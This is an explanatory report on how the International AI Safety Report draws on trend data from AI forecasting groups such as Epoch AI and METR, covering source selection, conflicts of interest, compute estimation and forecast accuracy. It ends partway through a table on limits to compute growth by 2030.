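# How the International AI Safety Report uses evidence from AI forecasting groups

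## The report and the groups that supply its trend data

The International AI Safety Report reviews research on what advanced AI systems can do, what harm they could cause and how developers and governments can limit that harm. It covers general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can carry out a wide variety of tasks, such as the language models behind chatbots. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a Turing Award winner, leads the team of independent researchers that writes the report for policymakers. Three full-length editions and two shorter updates have appeared since May 2024.

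Every full-length edition has a section on where AI is heading. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain that governments want this section because they face an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench ineffective rules but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Nobody can test a system that does not exist yet, so evidence about future systems has to come from past trends and informed judgement. The report's writers take this evidence largely from a few specialist organisations, here called forecasting groups, which measure AI trends or gather predictions about them.

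### Mandate and authorship

The report originated at the UK's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Countries there agreed to support a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI, and the UK government commissioned Bengio to chair it. The government named the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as one of the models for the work when it announced the guiding principles. Under the procedures in its notice *International AI Safety Report* (2024), the writers should explain where and why experts disagree, and members may have dissenting views noted in the text.

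The AI report resembles the IPCC's work, but governments have less control over its text. Government delegates approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line. For the AI report, governments and international organisations nominate the members of an Expert Advisory Panel, which gives only technical feedback. The writers have full discretion over the content, and the Chair has ultimate responsibility for the report.

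The writing team for the 2026 report had more than 30 members, including lead writers Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl. Outside specialists read early drafts on their own subjects. A consolidated draft then went to the Expert Advisory Panel, a group of Senior Advisers, and reviewers from industry and civil society. The Senior Advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell, the economist Daron Acemoglu and Arvind Narayanan, who have quite different expectations of AI. The industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so companies whose products the report assesses saw it before publication. The writers adopted comments they thought appropriate, and no reviewer had a veto.

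The secretariat that provides day-to-day support is in the UK AI Security Institute, a government body (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026). Staff of Mila, a Quebec research institute to which Bengio belongs, also work in the secretariat.

The report has always followed a rule against making specific policy recommendations. Its writers can tell a minister how fast a trend is moving and how far it might continue, but not whether to regulate. Any influence the report has on policy therefore comes through its findings, so the wording of a statement about 2030 matters a good deal.

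### Editions and scope

The interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), came out in May 2024, in time for a second summit in Seoul. Seventy-five experts contributed. The main text had about 85 pages, including seven on recent trends in AI and another five on "capability progress in coming years". It covered only general-purpose AI, because its abilities had advanced fastest, and the later editions did the same.

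The 2025 report, the first full edition, came out in January 2025, ahead of the AI Action Summit in Paris. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) gives the number of contributors as 96, which the UK government rounds up to 100 on its page. The report was far longer than its predecessor, with a main text of some 215 pages, about 15 of them on future capabilities. It was slightly out of date when it was published, because the writers stopped work on 5 December 2024 and OpenAI then shared early test results for a model called o3, which beat all earlier models on several of the hardest tests. Bengio added a Chair's note at the front to cover these results.

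Two Key Updates followed, because a yearly report could not keep up with the field. In the first, published in October 2025, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025, *International AI Safety Report*) described advances in capabilities since January and what they meant for several risks. The second, dated 25 November 2025 (Australian Government, *Second key update*, 2025), covers technical safeguards and risk management. The October update is the relevant one for evidence about the direction of AI.

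The 2026 report, to which more than 100 experts contributed, appeared on 3 February 2026, before the AI Impact Summit in India. It is 220 pages long, according to *Yoshua Bengio*, a Transformer article based on an interview with the report's Chair, but the main text takes up fewer than 150 of them. It is shorter than the previous year's report partly because the writers narrowed its scope to "emerging risks", which they define as those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They dropped the previous report's separate sections on bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts.

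Bengio gives two reasons for narrowing the report. Rigorous analysis is more valuable at the frontier because uncertainty is high there, and a narrower report overlaps less with the United Nations' own scientific panel on AI. The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, according to the United Nations.

The same edition also added a date to the heading of its section on future capabilities. The heading was "Capability progress in coming years" in 2024, "Capabilities in coming years" in 2025 and "Capabilities by 2030" in 2026. Bengio wrote in his 2026 foreword that the team had drawn on new research by two outside organisations "to present more specific scenarios and forecasts". Readers can check a statement about 2030 against events, which they can hardly do with one about "coming years", so the quality of the underlying data matters more.

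### US participation

The United States nominated Saif M. Khan of the US Department of Commerce to the Expert Advisory Panel for the first two full-length editions. In the 4 July 2025 version of the UK government's list of panel members, *International AI Safety Report*, Abby Warren, a deputy general counsel in the same department, had replaced him. The October Key Update still describes a panel of 30 countries and three international organisations.

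The 2026 report has no US nominee, but the other 29 countries on the 2025 list all remained. The phrase "over 30 countries and international organisations", which recurs in the 2026 edition, is accurate only if one counts the countries and organisations together. In the notice of *International AI Safety Report 2026* on Bengio's website, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) list 29 nations, plus the UN, the OECD and the EU.

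When the report came out, Bengio confirmed that the United States had declined to back it, though he said US officials had commented on earlier versions. The Department of Commerce did not respond to press questions, and nobody has established whether the administration objected to the content or was pulling back from international agreements in general.

The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* describes a move away from the language of AI safety during 2025. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit in February that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. In June the Department of Commerce dropped the word "safety" from the name of its AI institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But the department still had a nominee on the panel a month after the renaming, so the policy change does not by itself explain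 the decision, which became public only the following February.

The effect on the report's evidence looks small. The panel never controlled the text, researchers at Stanford, Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology stayed in the writing group, and the large American AI companies still reviewed the draft. But the report lost the standing that came from the backing of the United States government, in whose country most leading AI developers are based.

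### Compute, exponential growth and extrapolation

Much of the trend data concerns training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. (FLOP/s measures speed, in operations per second.) Analysts write these very large totals as powers of ten, so an increase from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP is tenfold.

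Training compute has grown roughly exponentially, meaning it has multiplied by a similar factor each year instead of rising by a similar amount. A quantity that starts at 1 and multiplies by 4 every year reaches 4 after one year, 16 after two and 64 after three. If it gained 3 every year instead, it would also reach 4 after one year, but only 10 after three. In general, a quantity that multiplies by g each year is g^t times its starting value after t years.

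Doubling time is another way to express the same rate. A quantity that grows fourfold in a year doubles every six months. Over three years it doubles six times, and 2^6 is again 64. For any yearly growth factor g, the doubling time in years is ln 2 / ln g, where ln is the natural logarithm. The conversion is useful because the report gives some trends as a yearly multiple and others as a doubling time in months.

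Extrapolation means extending a past trend into the future on the assumption that it continues. Exponential growth appears as a straight line on a chart whose vertical axis rises in powers of ten, so an analyst can extrapolate by extending the line with a ruler. The result is sensitive to the estimated growth factor. If the true factor in the example were 3 instead of 4, the quantity would reach 27 instead of 64 after three years, and 729 instead of 4,096 after six. An error that is hard to see in the historical data can therefore dominate a projection to the end of the decade.

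An extrapolation can fail because the estimated rate is wrong or because the trend stops. The International AI Safety Report generally attaches a condition to its extrapolations, as when it projects software skills "if capabilities continue to improve at their current rate". The calculation shows what follows if that condition holds, but evidence that it will hold has to come from elsewhere, for example from a study of whether enough chips and electricity will be available.

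### The forecasting groups

**Epoch AI** is a research institute that tracks the inputs and outputs of AI development. Its best-known product is a database of AI models that estimates the compute used to train each one. Epoch AI's analysts can calculate this from the model's size and the amount of training data if the developer publishes both. Otherwise, they may work from the number of chips, their speed and the length of training. Many leading developers now disclose little, so estimates for individual models can be quite uncertain. Bengio and colleagues write only that GPT-5 was "likely" trained with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI also collects scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems), runs some of the benchmarks itself and estimates AI companies' revenue. Its researchers have been in the writing group for all three full-length editions of the report.

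**METR** (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) tests how much work AI systems can do on their own. The report draws on a 2025 study by Thomas Kwa and colleagues, who assembled a set of software and research tasks, established how long skilled people need for each, and ran successive AI models on them. From the results they calculated each model's time horizon, which is the length of task at which it succeeds at a given rate, usually 50% or 80%. Plotted against release dates, the time horizons form a trend with a doubling time. Unlike Epoch AI's compute series, which measures an input to AI models, METR's series measures what the models can do, in a unit that non-specialists can picture.

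**The Forecasting Research Institute** puts precise questions about the future to AI experts and superforecasters, who are generalists selected for their accuracy on past questions. The 2026 report draws on questions such as how well AI models will do on a hard mathematics test by a given year and what share of US electricity AI will consume by the end of 2030. Respondents give probabilities or estimates, and the institute reports the median (the middle answer). These answers are already forecasts, so nobody has to extrapolate them, but their value depends on the respondents' judgement.

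**The OECD scenario team** works for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, an intergovernmental body that also nominates a member of the report's Expert Advisory Panel. The team drew on experts and published evidence to describe four possible states of AI in 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It gives each scenario a possible pathway and a historical parallel. The parallel for stalled progress is the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off. The 2026 report presents all four scenarios as plausible and assigns them no probabilities.

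The table shows where the main kinds of evidence appear. The second Key Update is absent because its subject is safeguards.

| Group | Kind of evidence | Editions |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Growth of training compute | 2024 interim report, 2025 report, 2026 report |
| Epoch AI | Benchmark scores over time | 2025 report, first Key Update, 2026 report |
| Epoch AI | Revenue of AI companies | 2026 report |
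| METR | Time horizons | First Key Update, 2026 report |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Forecasts by experts and superforecasters | 2026 report |
| OECD | Scenarios for 2030 | 2026 report |

The 2026 report had more kinds of evidence to draw on, but the four groups are not independent sources. The mathematics test in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey is FrontierMath, and the report takes its FrontierMath scores from Epoch AI. The OECD cites METR's study in its scenario of stalled progress and Epoch AI's compute data in its scenario of continued progress. If Epoch AI or METR measured something badly, the error could carry into the OECD's scenarios and perhaps into the surveyed experts' expectations, and agreement between the groups would not reveal it.

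## Choosing the sources

The groups that measure AI trends publish much of their work on their own websites or as preprints, which are papers released before a journal or conference has reviewed them. Peer review can take a year, and training compute for leading models has grown about fourfold a year. The International AI Safety Report therefore had to decide which unreviewed work to accept and how much to tell readers about who produced it.

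### The six criteria

In the 2024 interim report, Bengio accepted sources without peer review because the field was developing so quickly. The writers promised to cite "only high-quality sources" and listed six criteria for them:

- The work makes an original contribution that advances the field.
- It engages fully with the existing literature and interprets it accurately.
- It discusses possible objections in good faith.
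- It describes its methods clearly and examines the choice of methods critically.
- It points out the limits of those methods.
- It has influenced other scientists.

The International AI Safety Report does not explain how many of the six criteria a source must meet, or who decides. None of the criteria concerns funding, so a study can meet all six even if its funder has a stake in the result. The criteria also don't require authors to publish their data, or a second team to have reached a similar figure. Both requirements would be useful for trend data, because a database of compute estimates contains hundreds of small judgements that outsiders can check only by looking at the entries.

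Epoch AI's chart of training compute in the interim report does well on methods and limits. Its caption gives an expected error of up to a factor of two for most models and up to a factor of five for recent undisclosed ones such as GPT-4. The chart also does well on influence, but that criterion favours established sources, because once most analysts use one database, a rival series starts at a disadvantage however good its method is.

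Many of the cited documents could not meet the criteria, which are for research papers, because the writers also needed other kinds of document. The report cites announcements of cloud partnerships by OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere as evidence that AI developers work closely with technology giants, and a news story in The Information for an estimate that OpenAI's systems cost $700,000 a day to run in April 2023. Such documents have no methods section and discuss no objections, but it is still reasonable to cite an announcement as evidence that a deal happened. The two sections on recent trends and future capabilities cite 111 works. Of these, 55 are preprints, web pages, news articles, or reports self-published by companies or institutes. The other 56 came out in journals, in conference or workshop proceedings, or as a book.

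For the 2025 report, Bengio kept the six points almost word for word but called them "indicators" instead of "criteria", which is a better name because the list sets no minimum standard. The evidence in the Chair's note on o3 is weak by these indicators, because the early results came from the developer of an unreleased model. Bengio included the results but warned that there was no public information about the model's real-world capabilities.

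A good source is of little use if it doesn't support the claim it is cited for. The 2024 interim report attributes the shortage of AI chips partly to limited factory capacity and the semiconductor supply chain. It cites a New York Times article about the hunt for chips and, presumably by mistake, a paper about sign-language datasets. The claim is uncontroversial and no forecast depends on it, but the error remained after expert review. The 2026 report thanks an assistant, José Luis León Medina, for help with quality control and formatting of citations.

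### What the asterisk marks

The reference lists use an asterisk to disclose one kind of interest. It marks work published by an AI company and preprints for which at least half of the authors are affiliated with an AI company. Bengio gives this definition at the start of the 2024 list. The asterisk also follows the reference number in the main text, so readers can see which claims cite such work without checking the list.

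In the two trend sections of the interim report, 33 of the 111 works (30%) have an asterisk. In the 2025 report's section on coming years, about 60 of some 150 works (40%) have one. Many of these citations are hard to avoid because company researchers ran many of the experiments behind scaling laws, the statistical relationships between training resources and a model's performance.

The real share of company work is higher, because the half-of-authors rule applies only to preprints. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 has no asterisk in the 2024 list because it came out in conference proceedings. A journal article by David Patterson and colleagues, most of them at Google, has none either. The writers cite it for the share of emissions from Google's AI infrastructure that comes from running models. Peer review may make these papers more trustworthy, but it doesn't change the interests of the companies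 that employ the authors. The writers also put an asterisk where it didn't belong, on a press release from Talen Energy, a power company that had sold a data centre. The 2025 report cites a source for the same sale without an asterisk.

The interim report's trend sections cite Epoch AI's works without asterisks, and the 2026 report's section on capabilities by 2030 does the same for Epoch AI and METR. This is correct under the definition, because both are non-profit research organisations. But the definition covers only publishers and employers, so a paper describing a benchmark gets no asterisk if a company paid a non-profit to build the benchmark.

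### How much depends on each group

The interim report's trend sections cite 111 works. Seven are from Epoch AI, and none are from METR or the Forecasting Research Institute. Each work counts once, however often it is cited. A work counts as Epoch AI's if it names the institute as publisher or if the institute's researchers wrote it. Two of the seven are conference papers, three are preprints and two are pages on Epoch AI's website.

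Seven of the 111 works support most of the numbers that a policymaker would remember. The International AI Safety Report opens its section on recent trends with five yearly growth rates, and cites works by Epoch AI for four of them. Other evidence also supports some of the rates. The economists Diane Coyle and Lucy Hampton studied progress in computing hardware, OpenAI researchers measured efficiency gains in image classification, and Florian Dorner did the same for game-playing systems. The table shows what the report cites for each rate.

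| Yearly growth rate in the 2024 interim report | Evidence from Epoch AI | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute, 4x | Paper on compute trends | None for the rate |
| Training data, 2.5x | Database of AI models | Developers' papers, for the size of recent datasets |
| Algorithmic efficiency, 1.5x to 3x | Paper on language models | OpenAI on images, Dorner on games |
| Hardware efficiency, 1.3x | Paper on chip trends | Coyle and Hampton |
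| Energy for training, 3x | None | None |

Only the hardware rate has a second source for the same quantity. The International AI Safety Report cites Coyle and Hampton together with Epoch AI for a 50- to 200-fold rise in compute per dollar over fifteen years. That corresponds to growth of 30% to 42% a year, so the evidence agrees only roughly. Algorithmic efficiency has three sources, but the figure for language models, which matter most here, comes from Epoch AI alone. The energy rate has no citation in the section. It is close to growth in compute divided by growth in hardware efficiency (4 / 1.3 is about 3.1). If it was calculated that way, it too depends on Epoch AI's compute series.

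The forecasting groups also supplied a larger share of the charts over time. In the interim report's trend sections, one of the four charts came from Epoch AI. In the corresponding section of the 2025 report, two of the six came from Epoch AI and one from METR, which had compared AI agents with human engineers on research tasks.

One of those charts comes from a 2024 analysis by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI of whether training compute can keep growing at its current rate until 2030. The 2025 report cites this analysis for the share of the world's AI chips that a single company might hold and for the number of chips that manufacturers could supply by 2030. It also cites the analysis, along with one other source in each case, for the limits on moving data between chips and for the amount of usable images, audio and video. A serious error in the analysis would therefore weaken several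 parts of the report's argument. The surveys and scenarios in the 2026 report reduce this dependence only partly, because they also draw on Epoch AI's work.

### Writers who produced the evidence

Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI was in the writing group for the 2024 interim report and co-wrote four of the seven Epoch AI works that its trend sections cite. Anson Ho, also of Epoch AI, co-wrote the same four. Ho joined the writing group for the 2025 report and was in it again for the 2026 report. Besiroglu was in the group in 2025 but not in 2026.

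The 2026 list of contributors shows further links. Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought was a member of the writing group and had been the lead author of Epoch AI's 2023 paper on improving models after training. Sevilla, who directs Epoch AI, was an informal reviewer, as were Jean-Stanislas Denain and Marius Hobbhahn, who had each co-written earlier Epoch AI papers. Six of the seven Epoch AI works from the interim report name individual authors, and each of those six has at least one author among the 2026 writers or informal reviewers. Eli Lifland, another informal reviewer, makes AI forecasts and co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress. Bengio and colleagues print affiliations for the writing group but not for informal reviewers, so readers must already know who Sevilla and Lifland are.

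Scientific assessments normally recruit people who have done the research, and the practice here extends well beyond Epoch AI. The 2024 writers cite a single paper for the view that more compute and moderate innovations could lead to broadly human-level AI, and its authors include Bengio and Sören Mindermann, the interim report's scientific lead. A specialist like Ho knows where the compute estimates are fragile, which a generalist might miss, but he may also find his own group's method more natural than an alternative. The contributor lists do not show which sections each member of the writing group worked on, so outsiders cannot tell whether he drafted the passages that cite him.

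None of the three writing groups includes a writer from METR or the Forecasting Research Institute, so the overlap between writers and forecasting groups is mainly with Epoch AI. None of these organisations appears among the civil society reviewers in 2025 or 2026.

The process also includes people who doubt that trends in compute and benchmark scores reveal much about AI's effects. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, has been a Senior Adviser for all three full-length editions, and his colleague Sayash Kapoor was in the writing group in 2025 and 2026. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI will change the economy over decades because organisations adopt new methods slowly, even when the technology improves fast. If they are right, even a well-measured trend in capabilities could be a poor guide to what governments will face in 2030.

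The reference lists also include sceptical research. The 2024 interim report cites one paper for the view that scaling could lead to human-level AI, and five works by sceptics, including Melanie Mitchell, Yann LeCun and Judea Pearl. The sceptics argue that current systems lack abilities such as causal reasoning and common sense. Their works contain no yearly growth rates to compare with Epoch AI's, so a reader who looks only for numbers will find almost nothing from the sceptics.

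### Money and careers

In January 2025 Epoch AI faced a dispute over FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult, original mathematics problems that it had released in November 2024. It had not disclosed that OpenAI funded the work until 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 25% on the benchmark. Carina Hong, then a doctoral student in mathematics at Stanford, reported that six of the contributing mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's privileged access to the problems. Apart from fairness to the contributors, this access mattered because a company that has a benchmark's problems and solutions could train a model on them, which would make the model's scores a poor measure of its ability.

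Besiroglu acknowledged that Epoch AI should have been more open with the contributors. He said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of the o3 announcement, and that it should have negotiated harder. He confirmed that OpenAI could see a large part of the problems and solutions, but said the company had agreed verbally not to train on them and that Epoch AI was keeping some problems back for independent checks. The verbal promise is weak protection, since nobody outside OpenAI can verify it. Withholding problems is better, because a model that had learned the answers to the others should do noticeably worse on the withheld ones. Epoch AI also later tested the released version of o3 itself and published a score of about 10%, which counts in its favour, although that version differed from the one OpenAI had announced.

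Hong criticised Epoch AI and OpenAI, but his criticism also affects the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report. In his Chair's note, Bengio charts o3's results on FrontierMath and other benchmarks and credits Epoch AI, OpenAI and the FrontierMath paper among the sources, but he does not mention who paid for FrontierMath. The note also refers to DeepSeek's R1 model, released on 20 January, so he could still have mentioned the funding after the dispute became public. Readers should have been told about it, even though his conclusion that progress might be speeding up does not depend on FrontierMath alone, because o3 also did much better on tests of abstract reasoning and programming.

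In April 2025 Besiroglu announced Mechanize, a start-up he had founded with two other Epoch AI researchers, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett. It builds training environments with the aim of automating work. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, saw this as a sign that Epoch AI's research had been helping companies to build more capable AI. He was again criticising the group, not the report. The papers by Besiroglu and Erdil that the interim report cites date from 2022 to 2024, before the company's launch, and they include the data and methods that others need to check them. The launch is not evidence that the founders had adjusted their estimates to suit a future business, though it may show that they believed in rapid automation.

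A subtler problem is that Epoch AI and the Forecasting Research Institute have shared a major funder, the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). In 2023 Politico's Brendan Bordelon criticised the foundation's influence on American AI policy, particularly through the fellows it funded in Congress and federal agencies. He was not writing about trend data, but if one donor pays for much of the work on AI timelines, its interests influence which questions researchers study. Open data helps address suspicions that an estimate was skewed, but it can't make up for studies that nobody funded.

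### Dependence on a few groups, and missing perspectives

Narayanan and Kapoor also argued, in a 2024 essay, that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide governments, citing a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute as one example. The 2026 report uses the institute's surveys for more modest questions, such as benchmark scores, that people can check within a few years. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis have criticised METR's time horizons on technical grounds. Both pairs were criticising the groups' methods, not the report's choice of sources.

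The best defence of relying on Epoch AI is the lack of good alternatives. Stanford's AI Index, a widely used annual survey of the field, takes its training compute figures from Epoch AI, so it is not an independent second source. Lack of peer review is also a weaker objection than it was in 2024, because Epoch AI's preprints on data supply and algorithmic efficiency, both cited in the interim report, have since appeared at major machine learning conferences. The compute series still depends on Epoch AI, and the report could make this clearer by marking growth rates that come from a single group, as it already marks company work.

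In a view recorded at the end of the 2024 interim report, Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's member of the Expert Advisory Panel, criticised the report as too narrow. He asked that future editions assess the effects of AI on education, information and democracy from both a technical and a "socio-technical" perspective. The trend sections use little social science. Whether companies will keep paying for larger models is partly an economic question, yet the only source cited for their ability to pay is Alphabet's annual report. The economist Daron Acemoglu became a Senior Adviser for the next edition, and the 2025 report considered whether the returns would justify the cost. The 2026 report had a narrower scope, which took it further from the broad assessment Seoighe wanted.

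The interim report's evidence on trends includes little research from outside North America and Europe. It cites a few technical papers from China and the United Arab Emirates, such as those on the Skywork and Falcon models, whose developers reported training on trillions of tokens (words or parts of words). The report's contributors are more international than its citations. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation, has been in all three writing groups, and two Senior Advisers come from Tsinghua University. The 2026 edition added reviewers such as the African Centre for Technology Studies and the Indian industry association NASSCOM. But Zhipu, the only Chinese AI developer among the 2025 industry reviewers, is not on the 2026 list, and neither is any other Chinese developer. The writers therefore lost a reviewer who might have noticed gaps in Western estimates of Chinese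 training compute, which matters because Chinese companies now build some of the world's leading models.

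## Summarising the growth of training compute

All three full-length editions give a yearly growth rate for training compute: 4x in 2024, 4x again in 2025 and about 5x in 2026. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* shows that 4x a year is faster than the peak growth of mobile phone adoption (2x a year in the 1980s) and human genome sequencing (3.3x a year from 2008 to 2015). Over five years, 4x a year multiplies compute about 1,000 times and 5x a year about 3,000 times, so using the 2026 rate instead of the 2025 rate roughly triples a five-year projection.

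The rates come from Epoch AI's database of more than 3,700 machine learning models, described in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

### How Epoch AI estimates a model's compute

One method counts the operations that training requires. A language model consists mainly of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts, and it learns by processing tokens. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes roughly four more. The total is therefore about

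C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. A model with 405 billion parameters would need about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train on 15 trillion tokens. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and then N counts only that part.

The other method starts from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the maximum speed of each chip, the length of training and the utilisation, which is the share of maximum speed achieved in practice. For example, Epoch AI gives most of the figures for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained for 72 days on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of about 10^15 FLOP per second in the number format Meta used. At full speed, the chips would have performed about 10^26 operations. Epoch AI puts the actual total at 4 × 10^25, which implies a utilisation of about 40%. An analyst who knew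 only the chips and the training time would have to guess the utilisation, and guesses of 30% and 50% would give totals of 3 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25.

These errors are small compared with the factor of two, or five for recent undisclosed models, that Bengio allowed for in the interim report. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so a factor of five in either direction gives a range from 4 × 10^24 to 10^26. The 2025 report repeated the warning, but the caption of the corresponding chart in the 2026 report has no error range.

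Estimates can also leave out some training compute. Developers first train a model on a large dataset, which is called pre-training, and then refine it with further training. An analyst who multiplies parameters by pre-training tokens counts only the first stage. This mattered little when refinement used little compute, but Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after pre-training. The editions don't always separate the two stages. The 2025 report gives its 4x rate as growth in "compute for pre-training" in the key information, but as growth in training compute in the text.

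### Fitting a growth rate

Analysts estimate the growth rate by plotting the base-10 logarithm of each model's training compute against its release date and fitting a straight line. A slope of 0.60 per year means that compute grows by a factor of 10^0.60, or about 4, each year. A slope of 0.70 means that it grows by a factor of about 5.

Random errors largely cancel out in such a fit because some estimates are too high and others too low, but an error that affects all the newest models does not. Suppose Epoch AI had overestimated the latest undisclosed models fivefold but had the earlier ones right. In a simple calculation from the end points, true growth of 3.6x a year would then look like 5x a year over five years, or 4x a year over fifteen. A long series is therefore less sensitive to what companies have recently chosen to hide, but it is slower to show a change in the growth rate.

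The estimated growth rate also depends on which models are compared. Epoch AI fits one trend to "notable" models, which stand out for their performance, influence or wide use, and another to "frontier" models, the ones with the most training compute at the time. Bengio's interim report mixed the two groups by comparing an average notable model of 2010, at about 10^15 FLOP, with Inflection-2, which at 10^25 FLOP was the largest model of 2023 with publicly reported training compute. This exaggerates the trend because it starts from an average model and ends at one of the largest. The comparison gives a ten billion-fold increase, or 5.9x a year over thirteen years, while the report's own rate of 4x a year would give about 67 million-fold.

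The exact cut-off for frontier models seems to matter little. Epoch AI repeated its fit with the top 5, 10 and 15 models and found no statistically significant difference in the slope. Starting the fit in 2017, 2018 or 2019 also gave very similar results. These checks cannot correct for missing models. Epoch AI's dataset of notable models includes only publicly announced models whose compute it can estimate. If the companies with the largest training runs stop releasing the details needed for these estimates, their models will drop out of the dataset, and growth may appear to slow when it hasn't.

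### From 4x to 5x

The interim report's figure of 4x a year describes notable models from 2010 onwards, whose training compute had doubled about every six months. Bengio added that there was too little data to tell whether the pace had changed in the 2020s. In the 2025 report, Bengio kept the figure but applied it to "cutting-edge" models as well as notable ones.

By then, Epoch AI had revised its own summary figure. It had earlier found that the training compute of notable models grew about 4x a year between 2010 and 2022. *Training compute of frontier AI models*, which used data up to May 2024, recommended a figure of 4x to 5x a year after finding similar growth in notable models, frontier models, top language models and the top models of leading companies. Keeping 4x in the 2025 report was still defensible, because Epoch AI's analysis of scaling to 2030 also used approximately 4x.

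In the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues wrote that training compute had grown about 5x a year "for the most compute-intensive models". They cite Epoch AI's page of current trends and the study that recommends 4x to 5x. The study alone supports 5x only as the top of a range. More recently, Epoch AI has estimated growth of roughly 5x a year for frontier language models since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4x to 6x.

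Most of the rise in the reported growth rate between the editions comes from measuring different models over a different period. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* put growth for notable models since 2010 at 4.4x a year, close to the interim report's 4x for the same group. For frontier models since 2020, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* gives 4.8x. The 2026 edition identifies the group, but a reader who compared only the headline rates would probably conclude, on thin evidence, that growth had sped up since the previous edition.

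The confidence interval matters more than the revision. Growing 4x, 5x or 6x a year for five years multiplies training compute by about 1,000, 3,000 or 8,000. A minister who reads "roughly 3,000 times" sees only the middle of a range that spans almost a factor of eight, even if the trend continues.

### Scoring the forecast for the end of 2026

Bengio wrote in the interim report that by the end of 2026, if recent trends continued, some models would use 40x to 100x the compute of "the most compute-intensive models currently published". Growth of 4x a year from the report's publication in May 2024 to December 2026 would produce an increase of about 37x, close to the lower figure.

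The phrase "currently published" is ambiguous. Inflection-2 had the largest publicly reported training compute, but most people would have named GPT-4, which had probably used about twice as much. Elsewhere in the interim report, Bengio says that frontier models use about a billion times as much compute as Word2vec, a Google language model from 2013. Word2vec used 3 × 10^16 FLOP, which gives a third baseline of about 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

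The largest training run in Epoch AI's published findings is that of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the run used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The table compares this estimate with the forecast from each baseline.

| Baseline | Compute of baseline (FLOP) | Forecast range, 40x to 100x (FLOP) | Grok 4 as a multiple of baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection-2 | 10^25 | 4 × 10^26 to 10^27 | 50x |
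| GPT-4 | about 2 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^26 to 2 × 10^27 | 25x |
| A billion times Word2vec | about 3 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^27 to 3 × 10^27 | 17x |

The forecast came true about a year and a half early if growth is measured from Inflection-2. If it is measured from GPT-4, Grok 4 falls short, and a developer would need a training run 1.6 times as large as Grok 4's to reach the bottom of the range. GPT-4 is the fairer baseline, partly because Bengio named it in the 2025 report, where he restated the forecast as roughly 100x the compute of 2023's most compute-intensive models. This version is harder to meet because it drops the lower bound of 40x. It requires a run of about 2 × 10^27 FLOP, four times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

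Judgements of the forecasts that use GPT-4 as the baseline can't be very firm, because GPT-4's training compute is uncertain. If GPT-4 used 4 × 10^24 FLOP, Grok 4 used 125 times as much and passed even the stricter forecast, but if GPT-4 used 10^26 FLOP, Grok 4 used only five times as much. An error of a factor of two in the estimate for Grok 4 would also bring it into the 40x to 100x range.

In July 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Companies had released many newer models by then, and some may have used more compute without outsiders knowing. Outsiders can use the companies' ordinary services to measure how quickly a model responds to long inputs, as Epoch AI has done for GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, but they can't measure training compute this way. A model's speed and price give some clue to its size, but not to how long the company trained it.

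Indirect evidence suggests that larger runs were possible. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, capacity would grow about fivefold between the release of Grok 4 and the end of 2026, more than either the 1.6-fold increase needed to reach the range or the fourfold increase needed to meet the 2025 version. Companies may have used the capacity to serve customers or run experiments rather than for larger training runs. The 40x to 100x forecast therefore seems about right in scale and has probably come true, but public evidence confirms that it has only when growth is measured from the lowest baseline.

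### Whether compute can keep growing until 2030

Epoch AI's scaling analysis, which the 2025 and 2026 reports both cite, estimates how large a training run the world could support in 2030. Epoch AI assumed that a run would last two to nine months and that one company could obtain about 10% to 40% of the available chips or data centre power. It examined four constraints separately.

| Constraint | Largest run possible by 2030 (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 |
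|---|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 | 500 to 15,000 |
| Power across several US regions | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 | 1,000 to 100,000 |
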